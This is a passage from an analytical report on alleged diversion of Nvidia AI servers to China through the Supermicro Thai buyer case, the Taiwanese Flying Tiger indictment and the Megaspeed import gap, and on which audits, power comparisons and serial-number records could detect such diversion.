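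In April 2025, compliance staff paused shipments again but soon lifted the hold. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to get holds removed. Prosecutors do not describe a server count at this point either. Around the same time, Company-1 received the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China. These deliveries took about three weeks and were worth five times the amount that had prompted the first audit.

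The timing had an innocent explanation, since any Thai buyer would have wanted its servers before the permit rule began on 13 May. In January, Liaw had texted an executive at Company-1 about the deadline, offering to ship "all your 512 x B200 by Feb". If he meant accelerators, the offer was for 64 servers.

In August 2025, the compliance team ordered a stricter audit. Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for it by filling Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers, non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun estimated that the job would take about 100 people, plus forklift operators and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Company-1 also allegedly paid to entertain one of Supermicro's auditors off-site while the audit took place.

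Afterwards Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. This is the only precise count in the published accounts of the case, and it comes from the man who allegedly staged the servers. It may be accurate as a count of boxes, since an auditor who checks that every box is present and has the expected label will get the right total whether or not the contents work.

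Switching on some of the servers would have been a much better test, because a replica can't run the software that reads an accelerator's serial number. The auditor wouldn't have needed to test all 2,107. If one server in ten had been a dummy, a random sample of 30 would have included at least one about 96% of the time, and if they were all dummies, testing one would have been enough. But the auditor would have had to choose the sample, be present for the test and compare the results with Supermicro's own list of serial numbers. In a warehouse without a suitable power supply, opening the sampled servers and inspecting their baseboards would have been a reasonable substitute. Even if the servers had passed, they could have been shipped to China the following week.

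Several days after the audit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the hold was still in force when prosecutors brought the indictment. BIS therefore probably had information that the auditors lacked.

In December 2025, BIS sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, an official visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Some of the same dummies were allegedly back on display. Before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers and attaching them to the boxes and the dummies. During the visit, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

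Unlike the earlier auditors, the officer did not work for the seller. But the buyer's side still had time to prepare the warehouse and answered the officer's questions. The Justice Department's account does not include the officer's count or conclusion, so the visit may not have fooled BIS. The published evidence that the servers were dummies comes largely from messages and camera footage, which an inspector under an agreement would not normally have.

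### The role of the sales staff

Comparing Supermicro's records with Company-1's would not have revealed the alleged scheme, because Company-1 did receive the servers and both sides wanted the sale to go through.

Insiders also made the audits easier to defeat. The clearest example is Chang's alleged choice of auditor. Insiders could find out what worried the compliance staff and prepare documents to reassure them. Liaw's seniority probably mattered too, since compliance staff who wanted to keep a hold in place had to resist a co-founder and board member.

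According to the indictment, the compliance staff intervened three times in about ten months, and if the allegations are true, they were right to be suspicious each time. But they relied on evidence from people who wanted the shipments to continue. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting outside inspectors choose which servers to test, and by barring sales staff from lifting holds or appointing auditors.

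Supermicro had also pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. Gerut reports that the company sent equipment there six times between 2001 and 2003 through a distributor in Dubai. BIS alleged that Supermicro's senior director of strategic sales knew or had reason to know about the embargo, and charged the company with three counts of misrepresentation in its export declarations. Supermicro paid about $455,000 in total to three government departments. That case was far smaller, but the alleged misrepresentations were in the exporter's own papers, which would be useful as evidence under an agreement.

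### Comparing orders with electricity

Servers need electricity to be useful, so a buyer who claims to be the end user must have a data centre that can power them, or be about to get one. An auditor can ask about this even without getting into a warehouse. The alleged false leases suggest that somebody at Supermicro was already asking.

The published accounts give the value of the sales but not the number of servers, so any comparison needs assumptions. Nvidia's eight-accelerator servers draw up to about 10 kilowatts with H100 or H200 accelerators and about 14 kilowatts with B200s. In the table, all the servers are assumed to have eight accelerators and to cost $300,000 or $500,000 each, depending on the accelerator. These prices are only illustrative.

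| Servers | If all had H100s or H200s ($300,000 each) | If all had B200s ($500,000 each) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allegedly diverted in spring 2025 ($510 million) | 1,700 servers, 17 MW | 1,020 servers, 14 MW |
| Reported from the August 2025 audit (2,107 units) | 2,107 servers, 21 MW | 2,107 servers, 29 MW |
| All sales to Company-1 ($2.5 billion) | 8,300 servers, 83 MW | 5,000 servers, 70 MW |

The total comes to 70 or 83 megawatts (MW) before cooling, because the more expensive servers also use more power. OBON announced in May 2024 that it would put Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok. If Company-1 is OBON, it would have needed far more space. The spring shipments alone would have needed 14 to 17 MW.

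The 2,107 units were also in warehouses, where they would have used no electricity. At the assumed prices, they would have been worth $630 million to $1.05 billion. Data centre construction is often delayed, so a buyer might have had a legitimate reason to store new servers for a few months. But storing so many so soon after a rush to buy should have prompted further questions.

The count also looks low. Even if all 2,107 units had been real, they would have made up only 25–42% of what Company-1 bought, depending on the price. The audit may have covered only some of the orders, but then it couldn't account for the rest.

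To make such a comparison, a server maker would:

1. Add up everything it has sold to the buyer, and ask for the buyer's orders from other makers.
2. Multiply the number of each model by its maximum power use.
3. Ask for the address of every data centre where the servers will run, and the power available for them at each.
4. Confirm these figures with the landlord and the electricity company, instead of relying on a copy of the lease.
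5. Hold further shipments if the servers would need more power than the buyer has.

The fourth step deals with forged leases. The third may be difficult when the buyer rents space in somebody else's data centre, because the landlord's total power supply is a poor guide to one tenant's share. Orders from other makers are also a problem, since each server maker sees only its own sales and a buyer could use the same 10 MW to justify orders from three of them. An agreement to collect all the makers' sales records in one place could expose this.

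The comparison can only find large gaps. If a buyer with 5 MW available, enough for 500 H100 servers, buys 500, runs 450 and sends 50 to China, its orders still match its power supply even though 400 accelerators are gone. The difference might be visible in electricity bills, but consumption also falls when the servers are less busy, so a gap of 10% would be hard to interpret. A shortage of power also can't be used to tell where the servers went, since they might be in storage or with another company in the same country.

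Its advantage is that it can happen before a sale. By the time the auditors reached the warehouses in August 2025, the servers from the spring had allegedly been in China for months.

### How Supermicro and Nvidia replied

In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) described Supermicro as a victim of schemes that had misled both its compliance team and federal authorities. The company has cut ties with all three defendants. According to The National Law Review's *Super Micro’s Export Control Issues* (2026), it doesn't dispute that the alleged conduct may have happened. It argues instead that the people involved broke its rules.

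Two independent directors led an internal investigation, with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the forensic accountants AlixPartners. On 20 August 2026, Supermicro (2026) announced the results:

- The team found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known about the alleged scheme.
- It did not find that the company had directly sold controlled products to parties or places it knew to be restricted.
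- It found no evidence that the potential diversion made past financial statements unreliable.
- The company dismissed or disciplined some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

These findings are narrow. "Current" management excludes Liaw, who had already left. Prosecutors don't allege that Supermicro sold directly to China, so the second finding doesn't contradict them. The reliable accounts suggest that the servers were sold and paid for, but don't establish where they went. The announcement gives no figure for how many of Company-1's servers have been found. The investigators also examined only a selection of the other customers who had bought restricted products.

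In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor, a board-led review examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to get round export controls. The alleged scheme was already under way, but the review's work on exports mostly concerned possible shipments to Russia, so it may never have looked closely at Company-1.

Nvidia has not said how many of its accelerators went to Company-1. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that partners "must be committed to strict compliance at every level" and that Nvidia's checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. Hawkins and Lindberg connect this to another case from March 2026, apparently the one in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Prosecutors in that case allege that three people tried to buy restricted chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China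 through Thailand. Catching suspicious orders is useful, but it does not locate servers that have already been delivered.

### Where the case stands

Sun is the only defendant who has been convicted. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that on 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The charges the Justice Department announced in March did not include obstruction. Sun pleaded not guilty earlier in the year but has since reached an agreement with prosecutors. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, relaying the Taipei Times, gives 8 September 2027 as his sentencing date.

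His plea makes the core of the prosecution's account much more credible, since he allegedly staged the dummies. It doesn't prove every detail in the indictment or anyone else's guilt. Two days after the plea, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw still denied the charges, the most serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison.

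Liaw's trial is due to begin in March 2027. Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that the court postponed it from November 2026 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro that he argued could help the defence. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, has also requested documents about Supermicro's customers, including Company-1. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted nine people over other exports of AI servers to China, reportedly including two Supermicro employees.

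## Taiwan's 130 servers: a sale through a listed distributor

The Taiwanese indictment covers a much smaller sale than the American one, but this sale involved a distributor between Supermicro and the buyer. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, charged nine people in connection with an order for 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 accelerators. At eight accelerators per server, the order included 1,040 accelerators.

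According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), eight of the nine face charges of breach of trust and forgery. The eight include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary and the distributor's chief executive. The ninth faces charges over money that allegedly left the distributor's accounts. No court has tried the case yet, and most of the published details come from the prosecutors.

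The companies in the chain were:

- Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary, which sold the servers.
- Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor whose shares trade on Taiwan's over-the-counter market. It bought the servers from Supermicro.
- Flying Tiger Technology, a server trading company, which bought them through Albatron and declared itself the end user.
- Chief Telecom, a data-centre operator affiliated with the phone company Chunghwa Telecom. Flying Tiger said it would run the servers in space rented there.

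### How a buyer got approval

Supermicro and Nvidia had their own rules for selling servers this powerful. 聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* gives the fullest account of them:

1. Nvidia had to put the buyer on its list of approved customers, known as the whitelist.
2. The buyer had to state in writing who would use the servers and for what, and could not resell them.
3. For an order of eight servers or more, sales and technical staff from both companies had to inspect the site.
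4. Both companies' Taiwanese offices and both headquarters had to approve the sale.

Focus Taiwan reports the inspection threshold as more than eight servers rather than eight or more, which matters only for orders of exactly eight. Under either version, a buyer could order seven servers, with 56 accelerators, without an inspection, and could perhaps do so several times unless somebody added up its orders. An agreement that used such a threshold would have to apply it to each buyer's total purchases from all server makers.

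Prosecutors have not explained how Flying Tiger got onto the list. It was an odd candidate because its business was selling servers and the rules prohibited resale. In February 2025, its president and the person in charge of the company, who is still at large, allegedly began planning to resell servers. They allegedly set up a company in Japan as a transit point.

### What the inspection found

On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's president signed a declaration that named Flying Tiger as the end user, Taiwan as the country of installation and Chief Telecom's data centre as the site. Staff from Nvidia and Supermicro visited the data centre two days later.

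Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing DIGITIMES, reports that the site was a working data centre but lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for 130 servers. If a B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, as a B200 server does, the 130 servers would have needed about 1.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. Flying Tiger had no lease to show and presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom instead.

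The sale still went ahead. According to 聯合新聞網's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*, the Nvidia manager knew that the document was only a quotation, hid this from Nvidia's inspectors, and then asked Nvidia to approve the sale before the review was complete. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) adds that he reported the inspection as complete.

It is less clear what the other visitors noticed. Tom's Hardware writes that nobody spoke up, which could mean that several people saw the problem. Prosecutors describe the colleagues as "unsuspecting". This is plausible because a visitor to a shared data centre can't easily tell which racks belong to which tenant. Asking the landlord might not have helped either, since Chief Telecom's own project manager allegedly helped make the rental look real.

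The visit also took place before Supermicro had delivered any servers, so the inspectors could only judge whether the buyer had somewhere to put them. An honest answer to that question would have prevented the sale. In the Thai case, the insiders allegedly needed thousands of dummy servers to pass an audit, but here a quotation and a few people's silence were enough.

### What the distributor changed

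Albatron hid where the money came from by paying Supermicro in advance on Flying Tiger's behalf. Supermicro therefore received its money from a listed company it already knew, and never examined Flying Tiger's funds. Albatron did not hide the buyer, since Flying Tiger's name was on the declaration and Supermicro's staff visited the site.

Those funds would have been worth examining. Taiwan News reported a market value of NT$10 million, or $316,000, per server, while The Next Web's figures imply an American price of a little over $500,000, so the order was worth roughly $41 million to $65 million or more. Flying Tiger apparently meant to pay with its own customer's money, because the plan stalled when that customer could not pay. A company buying the servers for its own use would not have depended on somebody else to pay for them. Flying Tiger had received only two servers when the plan stalled.

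聯合新聞網's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* reports that, after the payment failed, Flying Tiger feared Nvidia would remove it from the approved list if it did not complete the order. Albatron's chief executive then allegedly introduced a Chinese buyer. If the report is right, the approved list gave Flying Tiger a reason to resell the servers, contrary to the list's purpose.

The people who handled the sale also had a financial interest in it. Supermicro's two managers received bonuses of more than NT$1 million and more than NT$2 million for completing the order. Albatron's chief executive expected NT$6 million but had received only about NT$160,000. Flying Tiger allegedly gained far more, $21.2 million on the servers that reached China, or about $286,000 per server.

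### Correct counts and a false end user

Supermicro approved the sale of 130 servers and delivered them in three batches of 2, 64 and 64. The published accounts make it possible to follow all of them:

| Export in 2026 | Servers | Accelerators | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January | 16 | 128 | Straight to China |
| 30 January | 26 | 208 | Through Indonesia |
| February, two shipments | 24 | 192 | Through Indonesia |
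| By 11 April | 8 | 64 | Through Japan and Hong Kong |
| Stopped by customs | 56 | 448 | Declared for Japan |
| Total | 130 | 1,040 | |

The 66 servers that left in January and February match the first two batches, and the last 64 match the third. In all, 74 servers with 592 accelerators reached Chinese customers. The only discrepancy is the date of the second February shipment, which 聯合新聞網 gives as the 12th in one report and the 24th in another.

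Supermicro could therefore have reported 130 servers sold, Albatron 130 bought and 130 sold, and Flying Tiger 130 bought. All these figures would have been correct, and comparing the three companies' books would have shown no discrepancy, because the false entry was the end user. An agreement that collected only unit counts from makers and distributors would have recorded 1,040 accelerators in Taiwan when more than half were in China.

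Some evidence suggests that the distributor's stock figures were accurate. Supermicro's second manager allegedly discovered the scheme when he saw in the company's internal system that Albatron had servers available. He worked out that his colleague was selling to Chinese customers and told him so. Prosecutors say the colleague then gave him a share of the proceeds to keep him quiet. If this account is accurate, Supermicro could already see its distributor's stock, and one employee drew the right conclusion from it.

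Albatron's other records were much worse. Prosecutors say that between January and April 2026 it received four false invoices, worth about NT$39 million, for installing, wiring and configuring the B300 servers. Nobody did the work, and most of the servers were leaving Taiwan in the same months. False invoices for services can be hard for a listed company's auditors to catch because there are no goods to count. Misstating the number of servers would have been riskier, because Supermicro had its own delivery records.

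This suggests that a distributor's unit count can be reliable when the supplier reports its own figure for the same shipment. The distributor's account of who uses the servers may still be unreliable, since Albatron's chief executive had good reason not to correct the false declaration.

A count at Chief Telecom between deliveries would have exposed the scheme. Flying Tiger allegedly made another false statement to Supermicro to obtain the second batch, but there is no report that anyone checked whether the first two servers were running. The order of events in the published accounts suggests that the third batch arrived after the February exports. If so, an inspector who came before that delivery would have found none of the 66 servers that should have been there. Supermicro could then have withheld the last 64, including the eight that went through Japan.

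### Why customs stopped the last batch

Customs officers noticed an irregularity when the exporter declared the last 56 servers for Japan. They demanded a permit for strategic high-tech goods, which only Taiwan's International Trade Administration could issue. The head of the company that handled the exports applied for one, allegedly attaching false product information pieced together from pages of Supermicro's website. The case became public before he got an answer, and the servers stayed in Taiwan.

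The reports do not say what the officers noticed. The shipment's size may have played a part, since it was more than twice as big as any before it. The important difference from the earlier checks was that the officers had the servers in front of them and gained nothing from the sale. They could also demand a document from an authority outside the chain, so the exporter could no longer rely on the insiders at Nvidia, Supermicro, Albatron and Chief Telecom.

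Customs was not a dependable check, though. It had let five earlier shipments leave, including 16 servers that went straight to China. Taiwan News reported in May that the suspects had put false information on customs declarations to play down the technology. An officer reading them might not have known that the boxes contained restricted accelerators. A list of serial numbers for the servers that Supermicro had sold for use in Taiwan would have helped, because finding one of those servers at the border would have been a reason to stop the shipment.

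聯合新聞網 reports that Taiwan's coast guard came across the exports while investigating drug smuggling. Investigators made their first arrests on 20 May 2026, more than a month after the last of the 74 servers had left Japan for Hong Kong.

### How the defendants and companies replied

Albatron's chief executive confessed and cooperated, and prosecutors asked the court for a light sentence. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for the Nvidia manager, both Supermicro managers and the head of a trading company that allegedly found one of the Chinese buyers. They criticised all four men's attitude after the offence, which probably means none of them has confessed. The Next Web noted that Bloomberg had been unable to reach the Nvidia manager since his detention in July.

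Nvidia said it would work with Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Supermicro said that the two managers were former employees, that its cooperation had led to their arrests, and that it was not a target of the investigation. Prosecutors treat both companies as victims of their employees' breach of trust.

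Supermicro's cooperation may well have led to those late-June arrests. But the authorities began the investigation, and Tom's Hardware points out that Supermicro's audit did not find this sales channel. The company had announced the results of its internal investigation only four days before the indictment.

### Tighter checks since mid-2026

Taiwan has put the two companies' exports on a list of goods that officials must always inspect. Prosecutors count this among the harms to the companies, along with late deliveries and penalties owed to customers. Such inspections would be useful for an agreement, since officials could record the number of servers at the border themselves.

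Nvidia's changes have been broader. In July 2026, *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* (Nair) relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had removed more than half of its approved customers in Asia after tougher checks. Many were "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out computing power. Removed customers could reapply after making changes. Nvidia's staff now visit customers' data centres, verify contracts and interview end users, with oversight from the US Commerce Department. The Financial Times attributed the cut to pressure from Washington. The Next Web presents it as Nvidia's answer to the Taiwanese case, but the cut came before the indictment.

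Most of these checks resemble the ones that Flying Tiger passed. Nvidia's staff visited Flying Tiger's data centre in 2025 and saw what was supposed to be a contract. It is unclear from the reports whether Nvidia now verifies contracts with someone other than the sales contact, or whether its sales staff still have a say in the final decision. Nvidia has since announced a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

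In November, Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to LB.ua's *Nvidia припиняє постачання чипів до чотирьох азійських країн* (2026), another account of Financial Times reporting. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Fifty of Flying Tiger's servers went through Indonesia, but the halt would not have stopped them because, on paper, Supermicro had sold them to a customer in Taiwan.

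Nvidia's newest measure, which applies after delivery, will require neoclouds outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can verify the identity and location of accelerators. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also send people to check that hardware is still at the customer's site. In Flying Tiger's case, the software would have sent no data from Chief Telecom, which would have given Nvidia a reason to visit. But it is unclear whether the rule would cover a trading company that claims to use the servers itself.

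The software covers a little over 100,000 accelerators so far. That is about the number in 1,400 of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, or roughly 2% of the racks that KGI expects to ship in 2026.

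## Megaspeed: imports compared with servers found

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators, while Nvidia's staff had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, cites both figures. The gap of about 50,000 is about 37% of the imports, or enough for about 6,250 servers at eight accelerators each.

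Megaspeed began in 2015 as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road and took its current name in March 2023. It rents out computing power, largely to Chinese customers, which American rules generally allow if the servers stay outside China. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that the company's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. According to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity.

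### How Bloomberg and Nvidia counted

Bloomberg's figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data for 2023 to November 2025. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a Thai summary of the investigation, values the imports at $4.6 billion or more and reports that over half of the accelerators were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Accelerators are hard to count from customs records. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces a June 2024 record for servers worth $25.4 million imported by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The printed fields give the value, route and product description, but not the quantity. The description includes "H800 80G MODULES*1", which could mean one accelerator per server or one baseboard of eight. At $300,000 per server, the illustrative price used earlier for the Thai buyer's older models, the shipment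 would have contained about 85 servers, with either 85 or 680 accelerators. The price makes 680 much more likely, but an analyst has to make a similar judgement for more than 200 shipments.

Newspapers have also reached different totals. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* repeats one from the Financial Times, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* repeats a later one from The New York Times.

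| Count | Period | Imports into | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The New York Times, October 2025 | June 2024 to June 2025 | Malaysia | nearly $2 billion |
| Bloomberg, relayed by Thairath Online | 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysia and Indonesia | at least $4.6 billion |
| Financial Times, relayed by NDTV | December 2024 to December 2025 | Malaysia | $4.6 billion |
| The New York Times, relayed by Hindustan Times | June 2024 to February 2026 | Malaysia | at least $4.8 billion |

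The first total probably missed a lot of hardware. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Megaspeed nhập ít nhất 4,6 tỷ USD thiết bị Nvidia* reports that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the planned American licence rule was due to start. That is more than $2.3 billion in six weeks, more than the newspaper had found for a whole year. Customs data can evidently be wrong by billions of dollars. If the usual error is missing shipments, the true gap would be larger than 50,000.

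Nvidia's figure comes from visits to Megaspeed's data centres. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia catalogued "Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs" (Nvidia's accelerators). Nvidia's staff apparently listed servers and racks, and somebody converted them at eight accelerators per server and 72 per rack. It is unclear whether the staff switched on the machines, read any serial numbers or also visited warehouses.

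The two counts may also use different units. If Megaspeed had imported 50,000 Blackwell accelerators, with two dies each, and 36,000 older ones, with one, it would have 86,000 packages but 136,000 dies. The import value is compatible with this explanation. Dividing $4.6 billion by 136,000 gives about $34,000 per accelerator, including the rest of the server. That is low for mostly Blackwell hardware, since Morgan Stanley estimated the accelerator alone at $35,000 in a GB300 rack. Dividing by 86,000 gives about $53,000.

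However, nobody has reported such a mix-up, and Nvidia would have had strong reason to point out a simple error in units. The arithmetic is weak evidence, because some mix of old and new accelerators would fit almost any gap of this size. Importers can also declare low values, and $4.6 billion is a minimum.

Epoch AI measures the gap in a third unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. It assumes that 80% of the missing accelerators are Blackwell B200s, so 50,000 accelerators equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents. That figure can't be subtracted from the 136,000 accelerators because the units differ.

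### The missing record

Most of the hardware came from Aivres, a server maker in San Jose, California. Aivres is a subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese server company that the United States put on its Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. American companies need a licence to sell to firms on this list. But the listing did not cover Aivres, so it could keep buying from Nvidia and selling as an American company. Epoch AI also lists Nvidia as a supplier.

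Aivres should have records of how many accelerators it sent to Megaspeed, with serial numbers and delivery addresses. With those records, an inspector could use the stock balance instead of the customs estimate, counting Aivres's shipments as the receipts. Neither Aivres nor Inspur responded to The New York Times.

Nvidia probably has its own count of Megaspeed's chips. It told the Financial Times that it does not approve a server maker's sale if the planned shipment is for Megaspeed, so server makers must be telling Nvidia who their customers are. If Nvidia's count is close to 86,000, its claim to have found everything is understandable, and the other 50,000 chips either never existed or reached Megaspeed without Nvidia's knowledge. If the count is close to 136,000, Nvidia's own records contradict its claim.

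### Where 50,000 accelerators could be

Goods in transit can explain very little of the gap between imports and servers found. The import figure covers hardware that had cleared customs in Malaysia or Indonesia, and most of it had arrived months before Nvidia's visit in October 2025. Double counting is a more plausible explanation. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would be in both countries' import data. Aivres's list could settle whether this happened, because the server would be on it only once.

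The servers could be in storage. In September 2024, an official from BIS, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, visited a Megaspeed data centre in Johor. Three people familiar with the visit told The New York Times that officials were concerned because Nvidia hardware was still in boxes. But 6,250 servers would be about three times as many as Supermicro's auditors counted in the Thai buyer's warehouses. Aivres's delivery receipts would show which addresses to check, though an inspector would have to open the boxes to confirm that the servers were still there.

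A power shortage could explain why servers stayed in storage. If 80% of the missing accelerators were B200s and the rest H100s, they would draw about 82 megawatts before cooling. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centers ended its contract with Megaspeed in Malaysia and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. A server maker that installs its own machines has start-up reports, and one that doesn't may still know when each warranty began. Servers with neither record are probably still in boxes, unless somebody else has started them.

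Some of the imports may belong to another company. Nvidia's figure covers only servers that Megaspeed owned, so it could leave out consigned servers that a customer had bought and Megaspeed only hosted. Aivres's invoices would show the buyer, and its delivery notes would show the recipient. Any servers where the two differed could be subtracted from the gap between imports and servers found. According to CNA, Apex took some assets as security for its advance payment, so it also had a reason to keep a list of them.

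Megaspeed could have lawfully resold some servers, though its business is renting out computing power. The simplest case would be a sale within Malaysia. Sales abroad have needed a Malaysian permit since July 2025, and Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that the trade ministry never gave Speedmatrix one. That rules out lawful exports since then, but most of the hardware had arrived earlier. Aivres would know about a resale only if somebody told it, for example to transfer a warranty. An agreement could require the seller to notify the server maker of each resale.

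The incriminating explanation is that the servers went to China. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the accelerators reached China after crossing several borders over a period of weeks. NDTV, citing The Straits Times, reported that Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found rows of empty racks without their accelerators. However, Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the 50,000 were diverted. A repair request from China with one of Aivres's serial numbers would be strong evidence of diversion, but a lack of such requests would be only weak evidence against it, since buyers of smuggled servers have good reason to avoid the manufacturer.

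### How Megaspeed, Nvidia and the US government responded

Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. After Bloomberg's report, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites and that none had found evidence of violations. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that on 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to make an inventory of its accelerators. It has not disclosed how many it owns. Without Aivres's list, the lawyers can count the accelerators present but won't know how many there should be. They will also have to find out what happened to any hardware at the Bridge site.

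Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed several times and that all the chips were accounted for. It still put Megaspeed and a subsidiary on its block list that year, and has restricted sales to Aivres. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia what records its board had received to support executives' statements that there was "no evidence" of diversion. A count of the chips by serial number, compared with Aivres's shipments, would have answered her question well.

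A scandal in November 2026 made Nvidia's count harder to accept without an outside check. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The two are not related, and China calls the suspicion groundless. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Jensen Huang returned to the job on 23 November. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed. Nvidia's staff were counting a customer's servers when their chief executive knew one of that customer's leaders, though none of this shows that they miscounted.

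The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 but has not published its own count. In October 2025, officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence, The New York Times reported. Later that month, Senator Cotton's office (2025) published his request for a Commerce Department investigation of Megaspeed, which the department had already begun. In November 2026, the Justice and Commerce departments promised to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List. The listing does not prove a crime, and it applies only to future purchases. Alibaba called the listing of Apex an error and said that Apex had never diverted chips.

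### Singapore asks for records from abroad

Singapore has tried to get the missing records through a police investigation. In February 2025 the police and Singapore Customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the police investigated whether anyone had lied in Singapore. The fullest account is the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published on 12 November.

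The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market. This was a common pattern. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a senior official who put the chips physically shipped to Singapore at less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, far below what Nvidia billed to companies there. To prove that a declaration was false, the police would have needed to follow the same servers through records in several places:

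1. The server maker's sales records, with serial numbers and the declared end user, which for an American company are mostly in the United States.
2. Singapore's customs records for the shipment to Malaysia.
3. Malaysian records of what arrived and whether it left again.
4. Import records or physical evidence from wherever the servers ended up.

Only the second set was under Singapore's control. The ministry said the police could not rely solely on the companies' declarations in Singapore and had to check them against records elsewhere, including in the countries the servers came from.

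The police asked for information about Supermicro, which the ministry described as relevant to the investigations. According to the ministry, Supermicro's cooperation was limited. Singaporean officials asked the US authorities for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025, and since September 2025 the police have repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. By November 2026, Singapore had still received little help.

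Supermicro disputes this. According to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*, the company said that it had voluntarily provided information and engaged with every request from Singapore, and that Megaspeed had never been a customer.

The two accounts of Megaspeed's purchases may be compatible. The ministry did not say that Supermicro sold to Megaspeed, and its investigation covers several companies. South China Morning Post's *Singapore scrutinises exports to Malaysia of China-banned Nvidia chips* reported in March 2025 that the investigation involved servers from both Dell and Supermicro. A server maker that sells through distributors can also truthfully say that a company was never its customer, even if that company uses its servers. It would therefore be more useful to know whether any servers with Supermicro serial numbers passed through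 the companies under investigation. The disagreement over cooperation is harder to resolve, because neither side has published the requests or the replies.

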